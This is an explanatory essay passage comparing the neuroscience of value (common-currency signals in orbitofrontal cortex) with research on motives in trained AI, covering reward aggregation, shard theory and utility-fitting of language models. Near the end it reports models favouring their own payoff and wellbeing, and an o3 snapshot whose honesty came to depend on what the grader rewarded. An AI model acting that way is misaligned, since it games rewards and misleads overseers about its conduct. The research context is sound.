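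Using this method in 2013, Daniel McNamee and colleagues found that one part of the medial prefrontal cortex had the same pattern for value across kinds of good. Lower down, in the medial OFC, they found separate areas with patterns specific to food and to consumer goods. In 2015, James Howard and colleagues reported a similar division using the smells of sweet and savoury foods. Patterns in the OFC depended on which food a person expected as well as on its value, while patterns in the vmPFC reflected value for both. Dang, Antono and colleagues found both general and sense-specific value signals when the options were sights and sounds (*Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, 2024).

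These studies suggest that the brain has both general value signals and signals tied to particular goods. A general signal in the vmPFC could serve as a common currency, but the scans don't show that people use it to choose. It could also arise after the options are compared, like the activity of chosen-value cells.

The brain cannot value every option by looking up stored values and adding them. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, 14 people stated how much they would pay for single items and for bundles. Then, in a scanner, they chose between these and an amount of money. They valued bundles at less than the sum of their items. For example, someone might pay 4 dollars for one item and 3 for another, but only 6 for both. This is compatible with a common currency if the brain calculates the value of a bundle when it needs it.

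Human scans and monkey recordings may not measure the same signal. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that scans often find value nearer the midline of the brain than recordings do, and that the two areas have few connections with each other. The difference in location may arise partly because fMRI measures the central OFC poorly. It may also reflect real differences between species, or the long training that monkeys receive before recording.

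### A common scale without a common currency

Fabian Grabenhorst and Edmund Rolls proposed in 2011 that the OFC uses a common scale instead of a common currency. On a common scale, the brain keeps separate values for food, warmth and money but expresses them in comparable ranges. In an earlier experiment, Grabenhorst, Rolls and colleagues had given people pleasant tastes and warmed their hands. Activity in the same part of the prefrontal cortex rose with the pleasantness of each at about the same rate.

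They argue that separate values are useful because an animal has to know what it is pursuing, and a value signal of 7 doesn't specify whether to eat or drink. This is a good reason for the brain to track which reward each value belongs to, but it could do that and also have a common currency, just as a price tag shows one number and is attached to one item.

The monkey recordings fit a common scale quite well. Each offer-value cell responds to one juice and adjusts its firing to the range of values available. But this adjustment isn't enough for choosing well. If the best food on offer is worth 10 and the best drink is worth 2, scaling both to a range of 0 to 1 would make them look equally good. The brain would still have to account for how much each range was worth.

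An intervention could help distinguish separate values on a common scale from a common currency. If the values are separate, disturbing the neurons that encode the value of food should change how a person trades food for money or trinkets, but not how they trade money for trinkets. Disturbing a common currency should affect all three trades.

### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

Recordings and scans show only that activity correlates with value. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta and colleagues electrically stimulated the OFC of monkeys to test whether this activity affects choices.

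Cells for different juices are mixed together, so an electrode can't easily stimulate only those for juice A. But because the cells adjust to the range of values, we can predict the effect of stimulating both kinds. Suppose the values of A range from 0 to 16 and those of B from 0 to 8, and each cell uses 20 spikes to cover its range. If the current adds 5 spikes to each cell, it adds the equivalent of 4 units of value to A but only 2 to B, so the monkey should choose A more often. Ballesta and colleagues found that a low current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices predictably. A higher current made the monkeys' choices more variable, because it disrupted both the values and the comparison between them.

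The S-shaped curve helps to separate these effects. If stimulation changes the value of one juice, the monkey switches between the juices at a different point, whereas disrupting the comparison flattens the curve. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. This suggests that the OFC helps compare values as well as supplying them.

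The stimulation experiments provide the best evidence from monkeys that value signals in the OFC can influence choice. However, they used only juices, and they don't show that the OFC is necessary for choice, because a false signal there might influence an animal that could choose without it.

In *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity*, Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes inside the human OFC and found that slow, coordinated rhythms reflected stable differences in people's economic preferences. Stimulation made people more averse to risk. This passes the intervention test in a broad sense, but a change in attitude to risk isn't evidence that the rhythms carry the value of particular options.

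*Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, from 2025, studies value in single neurons using choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Such a task can test whether the neurons' activity reflects the same trade-off between amount and delay as the person's choices. Looking for a common currency across unlike goods would require recording from the same neurons while people chose between, for example, food and money.

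### Silencing it in mice

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports the most complete set of tests in one species. Mice chose between varying amounts of water and sugar water from spouts on either side of the mouth. The smell on each side indicated which liquid was there, and its strength indicated how much. Across 335 sessions with 19 mice, a drop of the preferred liquid was worth about 2.4 drops of the other on average.

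In seven mice, the team used light on randomly chosen trials to silence the lateral orbital area, which is probably the mouse equivalent of the monkey's central OFC. Silencing made all seven mice choose less consistently. It also raised the exchange rate in some sessions and lowered it in others. In most mice, it strengthened biases towards one side or made the choice depend more on what had happened on the previous trial. The light had no effect in three control mice whose neurons didn't respond to it.

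The silencing might have confused the mice about what was on offer, because they relied on smell and the affected area lay close to brain regions for smell. To check this, the team took five of the mice and compared how far the treatment had spread into each of 12 brain areas with how badly each mouse chose. The lateral orbital area was the only one where more spread went with worse choices. But five mice are few for a comparison across 12 areas, so the check only partly addresses the concern.

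The team also recorded from 717 neurons in eight mice, and 42% of the neurons responded to the task. Unlike the monkeys' offer-value cells, many of these tracked the value of whatever was offered on one side, usually the same side as the neuron's hemisphere. If a mouse valued the water on the left as much as the sugar water offered there on another trial, a cell that tracked the left side responded about equally to both.

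The mouse cells therefore come closer to a common currency than the monkey cells do. Their responses don't depend on which liquid is offered, they respond to an offer whether or not the mouse takes it, and silencing the area disrupts choices. Kuwabara and colleagues describe the mouse code as spatial and the monkey code as good-based, and treat this as a difference in how the two species represent offers. The difference matters a great deal for the identity test, because a mouse could choose by comparing the left side of the brain with the right, without converting between separate values for each drink. The main weakness of the mouse evidence is that water and sugar water are quite similar goods.

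### Rats that choose normally without it

Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues got a different result in 2017. They silenced the lateral OFC in rats that were choosing between two rewards in varying amounts, a task much like the monkeys', and the rats' choices did not change. Silencing the same area did stop rats from adjusting their behaviour when the researchers made a reward less valuable. The silencing therefore worked, but the rats could make economic choices without the lateral OFC.

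One explanation is that well-practised choices no longer require a calculation. A rat that has faced the same offers hundreds of times might have learned which to take in each case, as a policy learner would. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving rats new choices. Some involved familiar pairs of food pellets in new amounts, and others involved new pairings of familiar pellets.

The results didn't fit the idea that the rats had memorised the offers. Rats with a working OFC handled new amounts as well as familiar ones. New pairs were harder, and the rats took some time to settle on an exchange rate. Silencing the lateral OFC made this initial difficulty worse, but the rats no longer needed the area once they had established their preferences.

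If rats stored the value of every pellet in a common currency, they shouldn't have had difficulty with new pairs. Suppose pellet A is worth 2 of pellet B, and B is worth 1.5 of pellet C. Then A should be worth 3 of C, and a rat should choose accordingly the first time it is offered A and C. The difficulty suggests that rats don't simply look up such values, though they might store them too imprecisely to use them well at first. The results also count against the idea that rats follow a policy specifying only what to do with each familiar offer, because such a policy wouldn't have helped them with new amounts.

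Practice can't fully explain why the results differed between rats and mice. The mice also had weeks of training with the same two liquids, yet silencing the OFC still disrupted their choices. They might have had to work out their preferences again in each session because their thirst varied. They also had to judge amounts from the strength of a smell, which might make them rely on the OFC more than rats with clearer cues. An experimenter could test whether the cues matter by giving rats the mice's smells, or by giving mice clearer cues for the amounts.

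### Damage to the human brain

People with damage to the vmPFC or OFC can still make choices, but their choices are less consistent, as Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2007. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a later study by Camille and colleagues in which patients chose between combinations of foods. The patients made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, more often than healthy people did.

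Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that such damage disrupts the very ability to compute or compare values. More frequent cycles don't require anything so drastic. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, but makes a mistake in each pairwise choice with probability $e$. A cycle occurs if the person gets only the choice between A and C wrong, or gets only that choice right, so its probability is

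$$(1-e)^2e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

If people make mistakes in 5% of choices, about 5% of triples form cycles, and if they make mistakes in 20%, 16% do. Entirely random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Noisier values could therefore explain an increase that leaves the rate well below 25%, so the patients may still have had values of some kind. Their damage was also extensive, so the study can't show which part of the region matters.

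Researchers can damage brain regions more precisely in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the central OFC impairs a monkey's choices after it has eaten its fill of a food and the food has lost its value. Damage to the amygdala also has this effect, while damage to the medial OFC, the hippocampus and several other regions doesn't. But monkeys with damage to the central OFC still have normal basic food preferences, which is hard to explain if every choice between foods depends on values in that region. It is easier to explain if the region is needed mainly when values have changed or the animal hasn't yet worked them out, as the experiments on rats suggest.

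Sripada describes the evidence for a common currency as broad and convergent. It does come from many methods, but the studies that pass one test often haven't attempted another:

| Study | Unlike goods | Exchange rate | Identity | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, monkeys | Juices only | Passed | Passed by chosen-value cells only | Not attempted |
| Ballesta and colleagues, monkeys | Juices only | Not the aim | Not the aim | Passed |
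| Perkins and Rich, monkeys | Attributes of one drink | Few neurons combined the attributes | Many neurons followed one attribute | Not attempted |
| Kuwabara and colleagues, mice | Water and sugar water | Used to define value | Passed by cells for each side | Passed |
| Levy and Glimcher, people | Food and money | Passed in the vmPFC | fMRI averages can't settle it | Not attempted |
| McNamee and colleagues, people | Food and other goods | Not the aim | Passed in one area, failed in others | Not attempted |
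| Camille and colleagues, people | Different foods | Not the aim | Not the aim | Choices less consistent after damage |

These results support the same conclusion only if the experiments all involve the same signal, which is uncertain because they differ in species and brain area. The experiment still missing is one that changes the activity of cells that respond equally to two very different goods, then checks whether the exchange rates between several such goods stay consistent with one another.

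### What else the activity could reflect

Brain activity that closely follows value might instead represent something that usually accompanies value. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, and each predicts a different result in cases that separate it from value.

| What the activity might represent | A case that would separate it from value |
|---|---|
| Attention | A cue for something very unpleasant, which attracts attention but has a low value |
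| Vigour, or how energetically the animal acts | A valuable reward that requires a slow, gentle movement |
| An action plan | An offer that appears before the animal knows which movement will obtain it |
| A map of the task | Two situations that are equally good but have different consequences later |

In Bartra and colleagues' analysis, the vmPFC mostly responded more to better outcomes. If its signal simply reflected attention, it should have been high for both very good and very bad outcomes, as signals in some other regions were. In the OFC, the same neurons followed different attributes as the monkeys moved their eyes, so attention seems to affect which values these neurons carry. A researcher who ignores where an animal is looking may therefore mistake a change in attention for a change in value.

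Vigour is a plausible explanation because animals usually move faster for better rewards. Kuwabara and colleagues tested this by counting licks. In one session, silencing reduced licks from 12.9 to 11.0 per trial, so it did affect movement. But choices weren't more disrupted in sessions where licking dropped more, so a general weakening of movement is unlikely to explain the results. A related worry with human scans is that activity near the midline may partly reflect bodily responses such as changes in heart rate.

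The evidence against action plans is strongest in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa (2011), in *Neurobiology of Economic Choice*, proposed that the brain first chooses between goods and only then plans a movement. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* tested this by showing monkeys the offers before the targets for their eye movements appeared. The activity of OFC neurons reflected the choice before the monkeys could plan the movement. Action plans are harder to rule out in mice, because many neurons tracked the side the mouse chose, and each side always required a lick in that direction.

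In the same monkey experiment, some neurons followed the value of a certain juice, as before, but others unexpectedly followed the value of whichever option required a certain amount of effort. Neurons can therefore encode the same offers by juice or by effort, which fits well with the idea that the OFC holds a map of the task, including everything about the current situation that matters for what happens next. Value would be one entry on the map, and other brain regions could use the map to calculate it.

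This explanation also fits neurons that respond to things other than the value of an offer. Abe and Lee had monkeys play rock, paper, scissors against a computer, and showed them the rewards they would have received for the options they hadn't chosen. Some OFC neurons responded to the place the monkey had chosen, and others to the reward it could have had. This information is useful for learning how to play, but it isn't the value of anything the monkey received.

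Padoa-Schioppa and Cai answer that OFC neurons represent the identity and value of whatever is relevant to behaviour, even when the animal isn't making an economic choice. In another experiment, monkeys had to remember which of two targets they had last looked at, and the activity of OFC neurons differed depending on the target. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai treat the target as something like a chosen good. This keeps the theory consistent with the data but makes it harder to distinguish from the map theory, because if any relevant fact can count as the identity of a good, so can nearly everything on a map of the task.

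A change in hunger is a somewhat better test. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes OFC neurons that respond to a smell associated with a juice and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. A map that recorded only which smell leads to which juice wouldn't change, but one that included how full the animal is could, so even this result doesn't exclude every version of the theory.

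Silencing the OFC can separate the theories more clearly. The map theory predicts that an animal with a silenced OFC will have trouble using new information, but not necessarily with familiar choices. This was true of the rats, which could trade familiar foods for one another but couldn't adjust when a food lost its value, and struggled more than usual with new pairs. The mice had trouble with familiar choices too, as the value theory predicts. To decide between the theories, an experimenter could train both species on the same cues and foods, then silence the OFC first during familiar choices and later when a new food replaces a familiar one.

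## Several learned motives in trained AI systems

Researchers can examine a trained network far more thoroughly than a brain. They can read every value inside it, change one, and rerun the same choice. This should make it easier to find out whether the network has one motive or several. The way developers train language models gives some reason to expect several.

A language model first learns to predict text written by millions of people who wanted different things. Developers then usually reward it for answers that score well with a preference model, a second network trained on people's ratings. They may also reward it for following written rules, and for solving maths problems or writing programs that a computer can check. These stages can reward conflicting behaviour. If a user wants the model to confirm a mistaken belief, for example, raters may have favoured agreement, while a written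 rule requires honesty. Each stage adjusts the weights left by the previous one, so habits from one stage can survive the next. But several sources of reward don't guarantee several motives, because all the stages could strengthen one general habit of working out what earns reward.

### Different answers, same update

Developers often add several rewards together within one stage. In a common policy gradient method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the learning rule compares each answer's total reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

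$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This number, the advantage, then replaces the reward in the update. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the right format, and writes four answers:

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.63 |
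| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.37 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.37 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.37 |

With summed rewards, the update strengthens the untidy correct answer exactly as much as each of the two tidy wrong answers, so overall it reinforces tidy formatting more than correctness. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this method gives the same update for every combination of rewards with the same sums.

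*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy, shown in the last column, that applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. Correct answers are rarer than tidy ones in this group, so correctness varies less and each correct answer counts for more. The method also gives an answer a larger advantage for winning on both criteria than for winning on one. If one of two answers earns nothing and the other earns one point, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 under either method. If the better answer earns both points, GRPO still gives ±0.71, while separate normalisation gives ±1.41.

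Liu and colleagues compared the methods on maths, programming and the use of software tools, and separate normalisation did better on all three. On problems from a maths competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% while keeping more answers short. Other researchers have since adopted it. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for instance, uses it to train a model that runs several searches at once.

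Separate normalisation doesn't always distinguish between answers. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three in which one reward is 1, 1 and 0 and the other is 0, 0 and 1. Each reward has non-zero advantages, but with equal weights they cancel exactly, and the update is zero, as it would be with GRPO. It's also debatable whether treating equal sums equally is a fault. If the designer values correctness and format equally, the first and second answers in the table are equally good. But as in Hungry Thirsty, the best signal to train with may differ from the designer's measure.

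Changing the weights on different rewards doesn't reliably change what the model learns either. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to get, models often optimised for it even if the harder one had a larger weight. Giving the easy reward only when the model had reached a set score on the hard one worked better. This gives the hard reward something close to strict priority, instead of letting the model trade one reward for the other at a rate set by the weights.

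Both methods still reduce each answer to one number. But with separate normalisation, the relative weight of correctness and format depends on the other answers in the group, so no fixed weighted sum describes what the training rewarded. The firing of a monkey's offer-value cells similarly depends on the range of juice on offer.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that reinforcement produces many influences on decisions, which they called shards, rather than a single goal. Each shard is active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile sets off a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship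 shard.

When several shards are active, each makes certain plans more likely to be chosen. A juice shard favours plans that end in juice, and a friendship shard favours plans that include friends. If these influences simply add up, the person chooses the plan with the highest total, but the totals change with context, as they do for a rat when it gets thirsty. An observer could still describe the behaviour with one utility function by including the context in it. Shard theory is therefore informative only as a claim about mechanism, that separate parts of a network promote separate outcomes and a cue can activate one part without the others. Pope and Turner were mainly describing people. The theory is hard to test because it offers no agreed way to count shards or measure their influence.

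### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked for such parts in a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

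The team took about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and tried to predict which way the network would go. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. Predicting from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. The network's choice therefore depended partly on the layout, although using the distances eliminated only about two fifths of the errors made by always guessing "cheese".

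A single utility function could produce a similar pattern. If cheese and corner each had a value that shrank with distance, an agent maximising value would go to whichever was close enough. But that agent's choice should depend only on the number of steps to the cheese. Straight-line distance also helped to predict the network's choice, even after the team accounted for the number of steps. When the number of steps was the same, cheese just behind a wall attracted the network more than cheese further away in a straight line. This looks more like a chick approaching food it can see than a planner comparing routes.

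The team then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of values that roughly maps the maze. In eleven of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. To check that the network used these channels, the team replaced their values with those recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

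Setting one of the 32,768 values in these grids to a high number often sent the network past the real cheese to the matching place in the maze. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Mini and colleagues didn't find a similar representation of the corner, so their evidence for two goals is mostly behavioural, although they have causal evidence for a separable cheese-seeking mechanism.

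Researchers have since made similar edits to much larger models. Anthropic researchers, for example, suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of a grader. Such edits can show that one representation affects behaviour, but not how several motives share control. That is easier to study in a maze where the goals are two different locations.

### Fitting one utility function to a language model

Most work on language models' motives has started from their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely each model was to choose one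 outcome over another.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the noisily rational model in inverse reinforcement learning. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the fitted model divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then the area under the standard normal curve below $z$, which is 50% when the two averages are equal. If the average is 1 for $x$ and 0 for the other option, and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the language model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

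Several measures of consistency improved with scale. Larger models had stronger preferences that depended less on how the question was framed. The chance that preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Simple programs could predict the utilities from the larger models' internal activity. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

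Mazeika and colleagues also worked out exchange rates. For each kind of good, they fitted a curve to the utility of having $N$ units:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Two quantities are equally good to a model when it assigns them the same utility. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned one Japanese life about the same utility as ten American lives, and it assigned its own wellbeing more utility than that of a middle-class American. Its answers to direct questions may deny these preferences.

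These ratios are sensitive to the slope $a$. Suppose two countries' curves both have a slope of 1, and one curve is higher by 2.3. The exchange rate is then $e^{2.3}$, or about 10 to 1. If both slopes are 0.5 and the gap is the same, the rate is about 100 to 1. So when a model's preferences barely depend on the number of lives, even a mild preference for one country can produce an extreme exchange rate. The ratio correctly describes the fitted curves, but it doesn't imply a strong preference based on nationality.

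### Order, wording and forced answers

Averaging over both orders of the options stops a preference for the first option from favouring any outcome, but it also hides that preference. A model that always answers "A" ends up choosing each outcome half the time, as an indifferent model would. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes this problem and reports a case in which a Claude Opus model's evenly split choices on matters of taste could have reflected either indifference or a preference for one position.

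The effect of option order varies widely, even among recent models. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two qualities a future update should improve. Swapping the options hardly affected GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemma 4 31B, but for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B it changed which quality won in nearly half of the pairs that had a winner. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that a small Llama model always took the first option, so any exchange rate inferred from its choices is meaningless.

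The order of the options seems to matter most when little else separates them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investments. When one investment was better in every way, position had no effect. When the models had to trade a higher return against a higher risk, position determined 14% of choices, and when the two investments had equal fitted utility, it determined 42%. This is what one would expect if the models had real preferences and used position to break ties. The effect is a problem mainly for estimating exchange rates, which depends on finding the point where two options are equally good.

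Measured preferences also depend on wording. When *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* translated its 18 dilemmas into English, the preferences it measured changed, although the models kept much the same positions relative to one another.

Allowing only two answers can also make a model's preferences look more complete than they are. Unlike the people in the apartment experiment, a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't say that it is unable to compare two options, so that inability is recorded as indifference or as a preference. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisive the answers were, but a model could answer decisively without a real ranking if it had a consistent way of complying with the instruction to choose.

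### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single ranking with random noise doesn't explain models' choices. They had seven open models choose between jokes, decide whom a runaway car should hit, and compare cities by population and isotopes by half-life. If the choices came from one ranking with the same noise for every item, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of the other two choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

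This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 and a variance of 8.5, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5. Then A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 84% of the time, and A beats C only 75% of the time. The rule fails even though the outcomes have a single ranking. But the model can't produce a full cycle, except by chance in sampling. Chawla and colleagues found one in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

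Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and in effect draws one at random for each choice. This can turn consistent rankings into a cycle. If food, water and safety each controlled a third of the choices of the rat with voting drives, its choices between meadow, riverbank and burrow would still form a cycle, with each place beating the next two times in three. A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted new choices as well as or better than one ranking in most cases. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking accounts for everything:

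| Who chose | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| People | 2.6 | – | – | – |

The last two columns are a reason for caution about treating several rankings as evidence of conflicting values. Conflicting values would be a strange explanation for a model's opinions about half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Similar confusion might also produce several rankings of people to save. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activity, and that related errors across items could look like separate rankings. Their method recovers up to four rankings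 reliably but does worse with five, so DeepSeek-R1's result of 4.9 for the moral dilemmas may be less reliable.

### From stated choices to behaviour

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the earlier procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, which confirms that models answer such questions consistently.

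The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The instructions described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. In each pair of pieces, one was written for an outcome the model had ranked high and the other for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

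| Difference between the two instructions | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models weren't already writing as well as they could. In the last, their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the promised outcome. The most likely explanation is that training had taught them to avoid helping with recognisable harm, while their rankings of countries or religions had no connection with how hard they worked.

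A preference can affect behaviour without affecting effort. Many people who prefer one charity to another would write the same essay whichever one received the prize. Zhou and Ackerman cite a related study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The fitted utilities may therefore be a better description of what models recommend than of what they work towards.

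*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games. Models' answers to direct questions suggested more concern for other players and the environment than their moves did, which favoured the model's own payoff. Predictions improved when the fitting accounted for mistakes in decision-making as well as preferences, though an observer who sees only behaviour can't be sure which parts of it reflect preferences and which reflect mistakes.

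### Whether motives merge

Mazeika and colleagues take the trend with scale to mean that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes how that might happen. An agent starts with many values and comes to see them as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts from the same moral intuitions as other people but ends up caring mainly about total welfare. An AI that valued curiosity, having more tools and storing resources might similarly come to value power in general.

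Pressure towards simplicity makes such a change more likely, while what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values, makes it less likely. The opposite change is also possible. An AI that values resources in general, but trains only where money is the only resource, might end up valuing only money. Ngo accepts much of shard theory but thinks it overlooks how thoroughly merging could change an agent. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it is useful.

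A commenter on the essay asked why a mind that values three things would replace them with a fourth, when it could use the fourth as a shortcut in its calculations and go on caring about the original three. Ngo answered that separate values often leave it unclear what to do when they conflict, or what counts as lying, and that a capable mind will notice and repair such gaps. The commenter replied that adding the values up would also settle conflicts. That seems right about conflicts, because a stable set of weights removes the inconsistency without removing any of the values. Fixed weights would also prevent losses from inconsistent trades, so the possibility of such losses doesn't show that the mind would replace its values. Ngo agrees that the account is speculative, and points out that people rarely systematise their taste in food.

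The fall in cycles is weaker evidence of merging than it seems, because random mistakes can produce cycles even when there is a single ranking, as with the patients who made circular choices. Cutting mistakes from 10% to 1% would cut cycles from 9% to about 1%, with no change in motives. A good fit doesn't show that the values are simple, either. The Thurstonian model has a separate average for each of the 500 outcomes, so it would fit unrelated preferences just as well, provided they were stable. Systematisation makes the stronger prediction that a few broad principles should generate most of those averages, including those for outcomes the AI has never had to rank.

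Newer models don't clearly continue the trend. In Zhou and Ackerman's replication, the fit was 93.6% for the small Qwen3.5 9B and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy this high leaves little room for improvement, so this is only mild evidence that the trend has stopped. For the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking and the older, smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two, but for jokes the older model needed fewer. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the frontier models it tested were the most sensitive to context, and suggests that they may be inferring what the user wants from the context and choosing accordingly. If so, their shifting choices could come from one steady aim, pleasing the user, that a ranking of outcomes wouldn't reveal.

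Researchers would have to follow one model through training to observe merging directly. The nearest evidence is a comparison of early and late snapshots of o3, which found that the model's beliefs about the grader affected promise-breaking far more late in training. Its honesty depended much more on what earned a high score, as we would expect if the model had gone from valuing honesty for itself to using it as a means. Ngo lists "getting high reward" among the broad values that an AI might arrive at, but expects it to be unstable because it has no clear meaning once training ends and there is no grader. Nobody has yet reported whether the late snapshot would keep a promise if it were sure that nothing would ever score its answer.
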